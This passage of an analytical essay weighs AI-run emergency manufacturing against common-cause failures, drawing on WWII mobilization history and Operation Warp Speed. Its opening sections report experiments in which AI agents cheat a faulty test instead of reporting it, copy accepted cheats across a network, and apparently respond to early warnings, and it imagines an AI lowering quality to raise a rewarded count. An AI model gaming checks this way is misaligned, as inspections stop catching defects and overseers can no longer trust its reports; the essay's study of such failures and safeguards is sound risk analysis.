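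A similar thing might happen in a group of vaccine plants if a badly adjusted sensor rejected good vials. Instead of reporting the sensor, a dishonest agent might alter the readings so that the vials passed, and agents at other plants could copy the method. The records would look normal, but the inspection would no longer detect bad vials. At Bayview, by comparison, staff could find contaminated batches because the tests still worked.

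It is unclear how far the results apply to factories. Each task was a programming problem with one faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. When the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. The results are a good reason to test agents in groups before trusting them with production, but they can't provide a failure rate for the common-cause model.

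### Lost skills and scarce chips

The damage from any of these failures depends on whether people can take over. If staff at an AI-run plant only watched the controller and never made the decisions themselves, they could end up as unpractised as Bayview's, even with the plant running at full capacity. Emergent estimates that new staff can take up to two years to qualify, so the plant could keep depending on a broken controller for most of an emergency.

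A planner who has not written a schedule for three years could probably manage a rough one, although it would waste materials. Taking direct control of a bioreactor is harder, especially if engineers have removed the manual controls or the AI has adopted settings that nobody on the staff understands. In the Deloitte survey that Jackson cites, only one in five companies using AI had a mature way of governing autonomous agents, so many may not have planned for staff to take over from the AI.

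AI direction also depends on advanced chips, and very few companies can make them. The Taiwanese company TSMC produces most of the world's most advanced chips, largely in Taiwan, and the Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the machines that print their finest patterns. A shortage of chips could hold up production even though, as Binder points out, chips would be only a small fraction of an automated economy's output. A war over Taiwan could cut off new chips while creating a need for more weapons.

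A chip shortage would be a slower problem than a faulty update, because the chips already in data centres would keep working. A country could also give emergency production priority over other uses of those chips. The shortage would be most serious if AI-run factories had to expand several times over or replace damaged equipment.

### Single points that already exist

Supporters of AI direction can reply that the critics compare it with an unrealistically safe alternative, because separate factories usually share some suppliers. If all ten plants in the example buy valves from one company, and that company has a 1 percent chance of failing, the country already has about a 1 percent chance of losing the output of all ten. Adding the AI controller raises that chance to about 2 percent, which is much less alarming than a rise from one in ten trillion to about 1 percent.

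Nobody may know that the ten plants share a valve supplier, because each plant's managers see only its own orders. AI could find this out before a crisis by comparing the plants' records. It could also find the many cases where a country relies on one plant for a vital medicine. If the government then paid for a second valve supplier, the overall risk would return to about 1 percent, and the country would keep the extra output. This use of AI is also fairly safe, because a mistake in a list of suppliers doesn't stop any machines. The list would need protection, because an enemy could use it to choose targets.

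Such work has some public funding. In December 2025 the American standards agency NIST announced $20 million for two centres, one to develop AI tools for manufacturing and the other to protect critical infrastructure from cyberattack. It also planned an institute for resilient manufacturing, with up to $70 million of its own money over five years and at least as much from other sources. These announcements show that the government sees AI as a possible source of resilience, but they aren't evidence that AI has yet removed any weak point from a supply chain.

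Critics and supporters of AI direction could agree on spreading the risk. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argue that a defence that relies on a single chokepoint is brittle, and that society should have many defences in different places. Their subject is keeping dangerous AI out of the wrong hands, but the argument also applies to factories. A country could use AI in every plant without relying on the same system in all of them.

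### Safeguards, their costs and how to test them

The table extends the ten-plant example. It assumes that each controller has a 1 percent chance of failing and that staff working by hand can make 60 percent of normal output.

| Arrangement | Average output (normal = 1) | Chance of total loss |
|---|---|---|
| No AI, independent plants | 0.95 | 1 in 10 trillion |
| One controller for all ten plants | 1.22 | 1 in 100 |
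| Two controllers with nothing in common, five plants each | 1.22 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Two controllers that share a tenth of their failures | 1.22 | About 1 in 900 |
| One controller, with manual operation that works nine times in ten | 1.23 | 1 in 1,000 |

Using two controllers doubles the chance that at least one fails, but the loss of one still leaves the country with about 62 percent of normal output. The benefit shrinks quickly if the controllers share flaws. If a tenth of each controller's failures also stop the other, the chance of losing both is about eleven times higher than if they failed independently.

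Buying from two companies may not make the controllers independent. In Vaid's experiments, every OpenAI model and both open models tested copied accepted cheats, even though the models came from different organisations. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. But Vaid also cites research in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did, so a factory can't rely on a company's reputation.

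A second controller means another contract, more engineering work and perhaps a less capable model in half the plants. To judge whether it is worth the money, engineers can give both controllers the same false sensor readings, faulty inspection tests and simulated attacks, then count how often both fail. They should also check whether the controllers share cloud or security software, because two different models can still stop at the same time if they run in one data centre.

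A factory that runs a model on its own computers can keep working if the internet goes down or a foreign government orders the supplier to withdraw access. It needs an open-weight model, which anyone can download, or a supplier willing to install a private one. Kapoor and Narayanan put open-weight models only months behind the most capable closed ones, and scheduling a factory may not require the best model. The owner also has to buy computers and employ people to maintain and protect them.

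If every plant installs the same local model, though, they all share its flaws, and an automatic update could still reach them all at once. A fair test of a plant's independence would be to disconnect it from the outside world for a week of normal production. This often reveals a forgotten dependence, such as a licence that the software has to confirm online every day.

Staged updates would limit the damage from a faulty change. After its failure, CrowdStrike began sending new detection rules to a small group of computers first, then to increasingly larger groups, pausing after each group to check for problems. Customers can also choose when and where to install the rules. Manufacturers could update AI controllers in stages too, waiting for one plant to finish several good batches before updating the next.

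Delaying a security update gives attackers more time to exploit the flaw it fixes. Lichtenberg cites a CrowdStrike finding that 88 percent of attacks using published demonstration code took place within 48 hours of the code's release. So a factory might wait a few hours between updating one group and the next for urgent security repairs, and a few weeks for everything else. Engineers can test this staggered schedule by putting a harmless fault into an update and checking that it doesn't spread beyond the first plant.

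Early warnings seem to help most against errors that spread between agents. In one of Vaid's experiments, a single cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat. One warning from an honest agent cut this to 12, and two warnings cut it to 2. But once the system had accepted a cheat, 82 percent of agents still cheated after a warning. Factories should therefore make it easy for agents to report a faulty test, and have people investigate before the system accepts any more work.

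Starting each job with a new agent may also help. After seeing a cheat accepted, 70 percent of agents cheated again on a second problem, compared with 39 percent of new agents that received only written notes and 32 percent of agents that had not seen a cheat accepted. A new agent would lack some useful experience of the job, which might slow production a little. Inspectors could test the whole arrangement by secretly misadjusting one sensor, then measuring product samples themselves with instruments that the agents cannot reach.

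Manual operation is the broadest safeguard, since it can work whether the AI has crashed, lost its connection or fallen under an attacker's control. But workers need to practise it, which reduces output. If a plant makes 130 percent of normal output with AI and 60 percent by hand, one week of manual practice each year reduces its annual output by about 1 percent. The owner must also pay to keep enough trained people and working manual controls. Few firms in a competitive market will choose to pay for this, so governments may have to require it or share the cost.

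The practice should include switching off the AI without warning the shift on duty, at a time when the plant has safe stopping points and enough stock to cover a poor week. It should measure how long the staff take to restart production and how much they make in the following days. A plant that needs three weeks to restart should hold at least three weeks' supply of its product, and more if its suppliers depend on the same AI.

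## Whether planning or building time set the pace in the Second World War

Advocates of AI direction assume that slow planning holds back emergency production. The American mobilization of 1940 to 1944 is a good test of this, because historians have long said that output struggled until officials found a good way to share out scarce metal, and then rose sharply. If they are right, a better planner, human or AI, could save many months in the next emergency. A better planner would help much less if output depended mostly on how long it took to build factories and train new workers.

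### From the first orders to full production

The US Army had fewer than 200,000 men in 1939, and troops on exercises used broomsticks as rifles, as Gropman recounts in *Mobilizing U.S. Industry in World War II* (1996). In May 1940, as German forces overran France, President Franklin Roosevelt called for 50,000 military aircraft. Britain and France had also ordered American aircraft and helped pay for new plants.

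The federal government financed many weapons and materials plants, which spared firms most of the risk. Critics had accused the aluminium maker Alcoa of expanding too slowly. Once government contracts offered it substantial profits at little risk, it built new plants, and production tripled between 1941 and 1943, according to *The Paradox of Planning* (Landon-Lane and Rockoff, 1996).

The new plants had produced few weapons when Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in December 1941. Field (2025), in *The economic consequences of U.S. mobilization for the Second World War*, calculates that barely 5 percent of the defence spending of 1940 to 1945 had occurred by then. Factories had finished only one in 12 of the 300,000 aircraft they would eventually make.

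When the car industry turned to war work early in 1942, trucks were easy to supply because the army could take them straight from existing lines. Most other weapons needed new tools and often new buildings. Rockoff (2025), in *Reflections on Alexander Field's The Economic Consequences of U.S. Mobilization*, uses Ford's switch from the Model T to the Model A in 1927 to show how much a changeover can disrupt production. Even that change, from one car to another, cut Ford's output from about 1.55 million cars to 400,000 in a year.

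The table combines the War Production Board's munitions figures, which Landon-Lane and Rockoff reproduce, with Field's estimates of government-owned factories and equipment.

| Year | Munitions output (billions of dollars, 1943 costs) | Government-owned plant, as a share of private manufacturing capital |
|---|---|---|
| 1940 | 2.8 | not given |
| 1941 | 8.5 | 8% |
| 1942 | 31.6 | 27% |
| 1943 | 56.4 | 41% |
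| 1944 | 61.3 | 50% |

Munitions output grew almost fourfold in 1942, the year planning was in most trouble. Fast growth was easier then because output started from a low level, but the figures suggest that bad planning did not stop the build-up. By 1944 the United States was making roughly 60 percent of the Allies' combat munitions, according to *The Economics of America's World War II Mobilization*.

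### Why priority ratings stopped working

The government's first tool for directing production was the priority rating, which legally obliged a supplier to fill an order before lower-rated ones. The highest rating was at first A-1. Officials could avoid blame for late deliveries by giving every contract an A-1, and main contractors could rate the orders they placed with their own suppliers, so A-1 orders were soon everywhere. In November 1941 officials split A-1 into ten grades, from A-1-a to A-1-j, and later added higher ones. Landon-Lane and Rockoff call this priorities inflation and say the A-1 rating became merely a "hunting license" for materials.

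Suppose a steel mill can roll 100 tons a week and has A-1 orders for 150. The mill can't tell from the rating which 50 tons should wait. Even when ratings are assigned honestly, they only determine which orders are filled first, and somebody still has to reduce the total ordered.

The War Production Board, a civilian agency that Roosevelt created in January 1942, tried to allocate materials factory by factory. Under its Production Requirements Plan, manufacturers reported their orders and stocks of materials, and the board decided how much each could buy. The plan became compulsory for about 10,000 of the larger contractors in October 1942. It uncovered large excess stocks, but the board had too few staff to run it and the army disliked it.

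### The dispute over what was feasible

In January 1942 the board added up what the armed services wanted that year, which came to about $60 billion. Its economists thought American industry could produce about $40 billion. By February the Army's supply programme alone had reached $62 billion, so even the $60 billion total was incomplete. These figures come from *Full Tide of War*, part of the official history that the Bureau of the Budget published in 1946.

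Impossible targets disrupted production. Contractors ordered steel, valves and machine tools for weapons they could not finish, which kept these supplies from factories that could have used them at once. Some shipyards held steel they could not use for 18 months while escort ships urgently needed it. In the summer and autumn of 1942, scores and perhaps hundreds of production lines stopped briefly because materials had run out.

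The economists Simon Kuznets, Robert Nathan and Stacy May argued for cuts, which General Brehon Somervell, who ran the Army's supply organisation, resisted. Jim Lacey's *Keep From All Thoughtful Men* (Hoover Institution) explains that the argument also concerned strategy, because the Allies had to know whether they could equip an invasion in 1943. In October 1942 Nathan told the board that the programmes for 1943, which totalled $115 billion, were impossible. The services gave way, and by 12 November the Army had cut its 1942 programme to $31 billion, about what it received.

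The economists were right that the targets were too high, but they underestimated what industry could produce. Output exceeded their $40 billion estimate by about 10 percent. Nathan and Kuznets had doubted that the country could build Roosevelt's 50,000 aircraft, but it built nearly twice that number in 1944 alone. An AI planner with the same data might have made the same mistake, since nobody yet knew how much output at the new factories would rise with experience.

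### How the Controlled Materials Plan worked

On 2 November 1942 the board announced the Controlled Materials Plan, which rationed only steel, copper and aluminium. Ferdinand Eberstadt, an investment banker who had joined the board that September, had put the plan together from British, military and industrial proposals.

The process began when the "claimant agencies", seven at first and later 12, each told the board how much of the three metals it needed. They included the Army, the Navy and the Maritime Commission, which built merchant ships. A committee compared the requests with the mills' likely output and gave each agency an allotment, and the agency had to cut its programme to fit.

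Each agency then divided its metal among its main contractors. Each share came with an allotment number, which worked like a ration ticket. Contractors passed the numbers to their suppliers with their orders, and the suppliers did the same until the numbers reached the mills, which filled the orders and reported their shipments to the board. Anyone who cheated risked a $10,000 fine and a year in prison. Some manufacturers sold small amounts to many customers, so the board gave them their allotments directly.

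Suppose the Navy asks for 1,200 tons of steel for landing craft and gets 1,000. It allots 600 tons to one shipyard, which keeps 500 for hulls and passes allotment numbers for the other 100 to an engine maker. The Navy has to build fewer craft with less steel, so it also needs fewer radios and welders, although the plan rations neither. The plan's designers hoped to control demand for almost everything by rationing three metals.

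The agencies always asked for too much. For the last quarter of 1943 they requested 19.6 million tons of carbon steel, but the mills were likely to make only 15.4 million. The board allotted about 85 percent of the request, which was still more than the expected supply, perhaps because the board wanted to keep the mills under pressure.

Despite its name, the plan left more decisions to others than the scheme it replaced. The board no longer decided how much metal each factory could buy. Landon-Lane and Rockoff therefore see the plan as a retreat from detailed central planning, which had proved unworkable. Such planning might be workable now, because software can process reports from 10,000 factories in minutes. Leontief's input-output tables were an early step towards that kind of calculation.

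### The test against monthly output

Eliot Janeway's 1951 history of the mobilization made the plan famous. Janeway pointed out that munitions output almost doubled between 1942, before the plan, and 1943, and most later historians agreed that the plan deserved much of the credit. HistoryNet still says the compromise that produced the plan averted a potentially crippling defect. Rockoff also credited the plan in an earlier book, but later came to doubt that view.

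Annual figures make the plan's effect hard to judge because it began in the middle of a year. Factories could use it from April 1943 and had to use it from July. Landon-Lane and Rockoff therefore used the board's monthly index of munitions output, which had already reached 86 percent of its wartime peak by July. Even if the plan caused all the growth after that, it raised output by only about a sixth.

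They also looked for breaks in trend, months when the growth rate changed by more than chance would explain. Total munitions output rose by 0.65 index points a month until January 1942, just after Pearl Harbor. It then rose by 4.35 points a month until December 1943, and afterwards fell slowly as the services cut their orders. There was no sign of faster growth when the plan began. Ammunition was the only category whose output growth sped up between those dates, in February 1943, before factories were using the plan.

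The unused allotments suggest that metal was no longer very scarce, since the agencies would otherwise have used all they were given. In the third quarter of 1943 they passed on only 93 percent of the carbon steel allotted to them, and they gave contractors less copper than the country was producing. Copper production peaked in June 1943 and aluminium production in October, because the mills were running short of orders.

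The office that allotted some of the aluminium for aircraft overstated its needs, and for about two quarters it did not make manufacturers cut their plans to fit their allotments. Aircraft production still kept rising until March 1944, later than production of most other munitions.

### What the timing cannot rule out

This is good evidence against the claim that the Controlled Materials Plan won the production war, but weaker evidence against planning in general. Landon-Lane and Rockoff also estimated the plan's effect on monthly growth after allowing for unemployment. Their central estimate is a gain of about 1.2 percentage points, with a margin of error, calculated from their published figures, that runs from a loss of about 4 points to a gain of almost 7. Even a large effect would be hard to detect because so few months passed between the start of the plan and the peak.

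The plan could also have kept output high by preventing new shortages. Landon-Lane and Rockoff doubt this, because a factory with its workers, tools and suppliers in place can usually keep producing if orders continue. They are probably right for most products, though the stoppages of 1942 show that working factories could run out of materials.

Another problem with the index is that it adds up the value of everything produced, whether or not the armed forces could use it. In 1942 factories were ahead of schedule on easy items and behind on the harder items needed alongside them. A planner who moved steel from surplus trucks to landing craft that were in short supply would have helped the army without raising the index.

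Much of the important planning also happened before the new plan or outside it. The cuts to impossible programmes came in 1942. Total output did not speed up afterwards, but it might have slowed down without them. Valves, motors and bearings were often scarcer than metal, and the plan had no good way to share them out. From February 1943 the board handled them separately. It approved delivery schedules for the scarcest parts and could move orders from overloaded factories to ones with room. The most detailed version of this scheduling, which traced parts through every layer of suppliers, lasted only until February 1944 because the paperwork, much of which AI could do today, took too long.

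It might also have started the Controlled Materials Plan sooner. The plan became compulsory eight months after it was announced. Eberstadt's files on it deal almost entirely with staffing, because few people experienced in materials control were willing to move to Washington.

Landon-Lane and Rockoff propose that the real limit on the pace of mobilization was the time needed to build factories and weapons, though they do not test this directly. They compare the mobilization to the California gold rush, in which the prospect of profit drew in people and money without any central plan. The comparison explains why firms built so fast, but it leaves out the harm that uncoordinated orders did in 1942, when the same rush of government money left other factories short of supplies.

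Aircraft plants provide some direct evidence on building time. In *Learning by Necessity* (2023), Ilzetzki finds that spending on buildings was most closely related to the floor space in use nine months later. So a plant extension paid for in January 1942 would typically have been in use by about October. Munitions output kept rising for more than a year after that, partly because firms started building at different times and partly because new plants needed tools, parts and trained workers. Planners can shorten some of those later delays.

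Even a small time saving would have been valuable. If better coordination in 1942 had brought the whole build-up forward by two months, the country would have gained about two extra months of peak production by the time output levelled off. That is roughly $10 billion of munitions, or a third of all the munitions it made in 1942. Gropman argues that better organisation could have produced more weapons sooner and might have shortened the war. So building time may well have set the overall pace while bad planning still lost the country a great deal of output.

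### How factories learned to produce more

Output also depended on how much each factory got from its workers and machines. Wartime aircraft plants are a classic example of learning by doing, because the hours needed for each aircraft fell as plants gained experience. But the military sent more orders to the plants it expected to deliver, so some plants may have gained experience because they were already productive, rather than becoming productive through experience.

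Ilzetzki addressed this by using changes in military strategy. When the military needed more bombers, bomber plants in general received more orders, regardless of how each had performed. In data on 61 plants, each additional 1 percent of demand raised output per hour by about a third of a percent within a year. The gain was 60 percent larger in plants that were already using their buildings and machines for more of the day. Under pressure, these plants sent more work to outside suppliers and limited the rise in absences. They also seem to have been quicker to replace near-handmade production with assembly lines.

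If this is right, some of the most useful planning of the war happened inside factories. That supports using AI to advise plant managers, a use Davidson and Hadshar also stress, but it is much weaker evidence on whether AI should allocate a country's steel.

The evidence from shipyards is more mixed. Sixteen yards delivered 2,699 Liberty ships, a standard type of cargo ship, and assembled large parts of each one away from its launching berth (Thompson, 1999 draft). Output per worker rose quickly, but estimates of how much the yards learned changed when *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?* (Thompson, 2001) added new data on their investment in equipment. Part of the improvement also came from lower quality. Thompson's 1997 version linked rising output at Calship, one of the largest yards, to a greater risk of cracks serious enough to endanger the crew. An AI system rewarded for the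 number of ships launched might also lower quality to raise output.

Field goes further and argues that the war made American manufacturing as a whole less productive. Its total factor productivity, the amount of output from a given quantity of labour and capital, had grown by about 3 percent a year between 1929 and 1941. *The decline of US manufacturing productivity between 1941 and 1948* (Field, 2023) reports that it then fell by 3.7 percent a year until 1944, or by about a tenth in all. Factories had to switch suddenly to unfamiliar products, and shortages led them to hoard materials and stop work.

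Field uses an example of two bombers to show how this can be true even though costs fell at aircraft plants. Suppose the labour needed for a B-24 falls from 100 units to 60 as workers learn. The factory then changes to the larger B-29, which takes 240 units at first and 150 later. Labour per aircraft falls during both production runs, but if a B-29 is worth only two B-24s, the factory ends up using 75 units for the equivalent of one B-24, up from 60, and productivity has fallen. If a B-29 is worth three B-24s, the factory uses only 50 units and productivity has risen.

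No ordinary market set a price for bombers, so nobody knows the right exchange rate, and Field's figures for the war years are uncertain. The comparison of 1941 with 1948 is safer, since both were largely peacetime years, and it still shows productivity falling by 1.4 percent a year. But it doesn't measure how well factories were working in 1943.

Ilzetzki's results come from comparing plants while they made the same model, so they leave out most of the disruption of changing products. Field's results include that disruption, along with the idle time and shortages in the rest of manufacturing. Munitions output still rose sharply because the country put far more people and machines to work on it. In the aircraft industry, labour and floor space both grew about two and a half times after January 1942, while the number of aircraft grew about three and a half times. Most of that increase came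 from added resources and a smaller part from better methods.

In a future surge, a government that keeps ordering new designs may lose much of what people in its factories have just learned. An AI planner that can redraw the production schedule every day could make this worse unless it accounts for the losses each change causes.

### Why the next surge may be different

The United States had unusual advantages in 1940. Unemployment was 10.9 percent that May, so factories could hire without taking many people from other work. Gropman counts five million still unemployed at the end of 1941, although Ilzetzki considers the economy close to full employment by then. The country also had 19 months between the German attack on France and Pearl Harbor to order plants and tools, and two oceans protected its factories from bombing.

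Those conditions probably made planning less important. *Coordinating the War Agencies*, another chapter of the official history, says that demands on resources in 1940 were too small to require careful allocation. Landon-Lane and Rockoff find that munitions output grew faster when more people were out of work. A country that starts with few idle workers has to staff every new weapons plant with people from other jobs, so someone has to decide which work can stop. Planning could therefore matter there from the first month, and the American record may understate its value.

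Neither better planning nor faster building could have fixed some shortages quickly. By April 1942 Japan had cut off almost all of America's natural rubber, and the country had effectively no domestic source. *The U.S. Rubber Famine during World War II* notes that experts had widely foreseen the danger, and that a stockpile or synthetic rubber could have reduced it. Planning for rubber would have been most valuable years earlier.

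To settle how much planning mattered, historians would need records that follow individual factories from the first payment to full production and give the reason for each lost week. If factories with plenty of metal and parts grew no faster than others of the same age, building and training time must have been the main limit. If they grew much faster, better allocation could have saved months. Ilzetzki's aircraft data provide some of this evidence, but similar data are needed for other industries. A comparison with Britain, which was already allocating steel when American officials went to study its system in 1942, would also help.

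Researchers could also give an AI planner the board's reports from early 1942 and have it predict the next shortages, though its training data may include histories of the war that describe them. The current expansion of missile production would be a fairer test if contractors recorded why each production line stopped and the planner made its forecasts in advance.

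## What early money bought in Operation Warp Speed, and what it could not buy

Operation Warp Speed, which the US government launched on 15 May 2020, paid for vaccine plants before anyone knew whether a Covid-19 vaccine would work, whereas the government knew roughly what its weapons plants would make when it paid for them in 1942. The programme is therefore a good test of whether a country can speed up production by paying early and accepting waste. It also gives some idea of where extra money stops helping, because it committed billions of dollars within months and still ran short of materials, trained staff and suitable plants.

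### Paying before the trials were over

Most vaccine candidates fail, so companies normally wait for the results of large clinical trials before they invest in mass production. Warp Speed paid companies to prepare for mass production while the trials were still running. Suppose the trials take eight months and preparing a plant takes another eight. Running them in parallel brings the first doses forward by eight months, but the plant may be useless if the vaccine fails. If the plant costs $500 million and the vaccine has a 40 percent chance of working, the expected loss is at most $300 million, which is small compared with the cost of eight more months of a pandemic.

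Companies also saved time within the trials. GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* (2021) reports that every company that had begun its large phase 3 trials by January 2021 did so before finishing phase 1, but after testing a small group for safety. One company reviewed its phase 2 results in three weeks, a step that might normally take it six months.

Officials also had to decide how many vaccines to support. De Notaristefani (2022), a retired drug-company executive who led the programme's manufacturing, recalls in *Operation Warp Speed* that some people wanted as many as possible and others wanted to concentrate on a few. The programme settled on three types of vaccine and two candidates of each. The mRNA vaccines, from Pfizer-BioNTech and Moderna, carry genetic instructions that the body's cells use to make a viral protein. The viral-vector vaccines, from Johnson & Johnson and AstraZeneca, use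 a harmless virus to deliver instructions for the protein. Novavax and Sanofi-GSK worked on vaccines that contain the protein itself.

If each of six candidates has a 40 percent chance of working and their results are independent, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.6⁶, or about 95 percent. If the six are made up of two vaccines of each of three types, and vaccines of the same type always succeed or fail together, the chance drops to 78 percent. If all six were of one type, it would be 40 percent. The programme may have been too small. *COVID-19 vaccine supply chains and the Defense Production Act* (Bown, 2022) cites an estimate that the government should have backed 27 candidates and spent more than three times the $18 billion it committed to six.

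Economists call money for building capacity "push" funding and money for delivered doses "pull" funding. Moderna received both. The government paid for its trials and helped it expand production, then in August 2020 offered $12.25 a dose for 100 million doses, plus $3 a dose if regulators authorised the vaccine by the end of January. Pfizer accepted only pull funding. It agreed to supply 100 million doses for $1.95 billion, and the government would pay nothing until regulators had authorised the vaccine and Pfizer had delivered it.

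The health and defence departments ran the programme together, led by Moncef Slaoui, a former head of vaccines at the drug company GSK, and General Gustave Perna, who had run the army's supply system. Procurement contracts that normally take six months took three weeks, according to American Affairs' *Inside Operation Warp Speed*. Military officers worked inside the most important plants and reported problems as they arose. When a Swiss producer offered to ship large production vats in six weeks, Perna promised to send aircraft the next day, a former health official told Fierce Pharma.

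### From drug substance to filled vials

Regulators worldwide had authorised 32 Covid-19 vaccines by the end of 2021, but most had little effect on the pandemic. *How manufacturing won or lost the COVID-19 vaccine race* (King, 2024) counts only five that companies made and distributed in time to prevent large numbers of deaths. Each of the five had a manufacturer that could increase production quickly.

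For Pfizer's vaccine, a plant in Missouri made small loops of DNA, and a plant in Massachusetts used them as templates for mRNA, the bulk active ingredient, or drug substance. A third plant, in Michigan, enclosed the mRNA in tiny fat particles and filled the vials. These particles form when jets of liquid collide in a small mixer. Pfizer had no time to develop a larger mixer, so it ran many small ones side by side. This approach, called scaling out, avoids the risk that a bigger machine will behave differently. Moderna added capacity in identical modules for the same reason.

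Viral-vector and protein vaccines are harder to scale because they need living cells, grown in tanks called bioreactors, often lined with disposable sterile bags. De Notaristefani notes that mRNA capacity is quicker to build than bioreactor capacity. Few of the companies owned all the plants they needed. *How COVID-19 vaccine supply chains emerged in the midst of a pandemic* (Bown and Bollyky, 2021) traced six vaccines to nearly 100 sites, many run by contract manufacturers, which make other companies' products for a fee.

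In the last factory step, "fill and finish", machines fill sterile vials, add stoppers and labels, and pack them. American filling lines were already scarce before the pandemic, and 14 plants eventually did this work for Warp Speed's vaccines and antibody drugs. At-risk manufacturing can make the shortage worse. According to *Resources, Production Scales and Time Required for Producing RNA Vaccines*, a company can stockpile drug substance while trials continue, but it fills the vials only once the trials have confirmed the dose. A large backlog can then reach the filling lines at once.

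### How many doses, and when

Warp Speed aimed to produce 300 million doses, with the first available by January 2021. The table shows how supply in the United States grew. The sources count doses slightly differently, and the first figure includes doses that were ready to ship.

| Date | Total doses | Source |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2020 | About 30 million | de Notaristefani |
| 31 January 2021 | 63.7 million | GAO |
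| End of February 2021 | 103 million | Bown |
| End of April 2021 | More than 250 million | Bown |
| End of June 2021 | More than 360 million from Pfizer and Moderna alone | Bown |

By the end of January the programme had about a fifth of the 300 million doses it wanted, and it probably passed 300 million in May or June. Sources differ on the deadline. GAO applies the January date only to the first doses, while Fierce Pharma describes 300 million as the target for 2020, which would make the programme about five months late. It was still extremely fast by any earlier standard, since nobody before Covid-19 had completed the clinical development of a new vaccine in less than four years.

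Comparing Pfizer with Moderna suggests how much of this speed came from early money. Pfizer had its own plants, staff and cash, and it finished first without any advance payment from the United States, although its partner BioNTech received €475 million from Germany and the European Union. Moderna had never sold a product, but with American money it had supplied 55 million doses by the end of February, slightly more than Pfizer's 48 million. A promise to buy may be enough for a large company, but a small one needs money at the start. But the money did not make up for Moderna's lack of experience. Pfizer and BioNTech made about 3 billion doses by the end of 2021, while Moderna shipped 807 million that year.

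The American lead was brief. Plants in the European Union overtook American plants in total output in May 2021, and Indian plants followed in June. By the end of the year, American plants had made about 1 billion doses, European plants more than 2.5 billion and Indian plants 1.6 billion, according to Bown, whose figures exclude China's own vaccines.

The slowdown was largely a result of policy. A billion doses was about three for every American, and more than half of those doses went abroad. The US government did not pay companies enough to build plants that would stand idle after the pandemic. In July 2021 it ordered 500 million Pfizer doses for other countries, but the contract does not appear to have required new capacity. Companies were also unsure when they would be allowed to export from American plants, which encouraged them to expand in Europe. Because the government had mostly stopped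 offering early money, the slowdown is weak evidence that such money no longer worked.

### What ran short

The shortages inside the programme are better evidence of what money can't buy quickly. Staff at one vaccine plant told GAO that they waited 4 to 12 weeks for materials that suppliers could normally ship within a week. If the same extra wait of 3 to 11 weeks delayed the new lines in the first section's drug shortage, unmet demand would rise from 880 crates to between 1,120 and 1,760. In May 2021 the equipment maker ABEC needed 16 to 18 weeks to supply bioreactor bags, and said that many customers reported waiting 10 to 12 months for them.

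Trained people were even harder to find. De Notaristefani says the programme struggled most to speed up hiring and training. Paul Mango, the former health official who spoke to Fierce Pharma, also calls the lack of trained labour the biggest obstacle. The government arranged visas for foreign technicians and asked for 16 defence staff to work in quality control at two sites. Such measures help a plant open, but they can't give hundreds of new workers several years of practice. Lonza, which made Moderna's drug substance, was short of skilled staff, and some deliveries to Europe were late.

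Suitable plants were scarce too. According to de Notaristefani, the two reserve centres that Warp Speed used, of those set up in 2012, lacked most of their equipment and had no organisation to run them. Warp Speed relied on 27 sites that companies had to set up or expand. In March 2021 Merck, one of the world's largest drug companies, agreed to help make Johnson & Johnson's vaccine. Although Merck had money, expertise and government support, it took seven months to start filling vials, and the plant it converted to make drug substance produced nothing in 2021.

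### How a priority rating moves down a supply chain

Warp Speed dealt with shortages mainly through priority ratings, one of several powers in the Defense Production Act. The federal regulations in eCFR's *Health Resources Priorities and Allocations System (HRPAS)* (2024) set two rating levels, DO and the higher DX. A supplier must generally accept a rated order and delay unrated orders if necessary to meet its delivery date. The supplier must also put the same rating on its own orders for anything it needs to fill the rated order.

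Suppose the government places a rated order with a vaccine company. The company passes the rating to a contract plant, the plant passes it to a maker of bioreactor bags, and the bag maker passes it to a supplier of plastic film. If the bag maker can produce 100 bags a week and has rated orders for 60 and unrated orders for 80, it fills all the rated orders first. Customers with unrated orders get 40 bags and wait for the other 40, because the rating changes which orders are filled first but not how many bags the maker can produce.

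Ratings do little to settle conflicts between rated customers. The Covid-19 vaccine contracts that carried ratings all had the same one, DO, so they ranked equally. When equally rated orders conflict, the supplier must first fill the one with the earlier delivery date or, if the dates match, the one it received earlier, regardless of which would produce more vaccine. Officials had to step in, and the head of one large supplier described nearly daily contact with "colonels and majors" over who would get what. A-1 ratings had caused the same problem on a larger scale in 1941.

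A company may not use a rating to buy more than it needs or to get delivery early. ASPR's *Title I*, the health department's guide to the system, explains that this prevents stockpiling and limits the effect on other manufacturers. The rule probably also left vaccine plants with little in reserve. De Notaristefani recalls that they were always running "hand to mouth" with materials. Companies also need special permission to use a rating for production equipment or plant expansion, so by default ratings favour current output over growth.

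Giving vaccines priority also hurt patients who needed other drugs. A rated vaccine order forced the contract manufacturer Catalent to break an agreement to fill vials of a drug for thyroid eye disease. Nobody knows how many similar contracts companies broke.

### Whether ratings made the shortages worse

Bown argues that ratings may have discouraged suppliers from expanding. When a product runs short, its price normally rises, and the extra profit pays for new capacity. If suppliers expected ratings to last and the price they got under them was too low, they had less reason to invest. Ratings would then shift scarce bags from one customer to another without adding many more.

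The rule forbids suppliers from charging more for rated orders than for comparable unrated ones, though they could still raise prices for everyone. They couldn't charge rated customers extra for urgent delivery, and such a surcharge might have been the easiest way to pay for overtime or a new production line.

Higher prices might not have been enough in any case. Suppose a new line for making bags costs $6 million and earns $2 million a year, but demand is likely to fall after 18 months. The owner would recover only $3 million by then. To break even, the owner would have to earn twice as much on every bag or receive $3 million from the government.

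Bown's argument is plausible but untested, and Bown says measuring such effects would take more detailed data. The price rule was probably a minor cause of the shortages. MilliporeSigma, Pall and Thermo Fisher, which all supply vaccine makers, announced expansions in late 2020 and 2021 despite the ratings. The shortages were also worldwide, and some had nothing to do with American law. AstraZeneca, for example, chose to use the same equipment and materials in 20 plants, which concentrated its demand on a few suppliers.

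People who ran the programme defend ratings as necessary for speed. De Notaristefani calls them "a very powerful tool" and says staff worked with drug regulators to find other sources whenever a rating threatened to cause a shortage elsewhere. This defence is convincing for the first few months, because a new bag factory takes longer than that to build and officials can only share out the existing bags.

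Pfizer refused a rated contract in July 2020, later ran short of materials, and by December was asking for a rating. This shows that a rating is valuable to the company that has one, but not that ratings increased total output, since Pfizer may have run short partly because suppliers were serving its rivals first.

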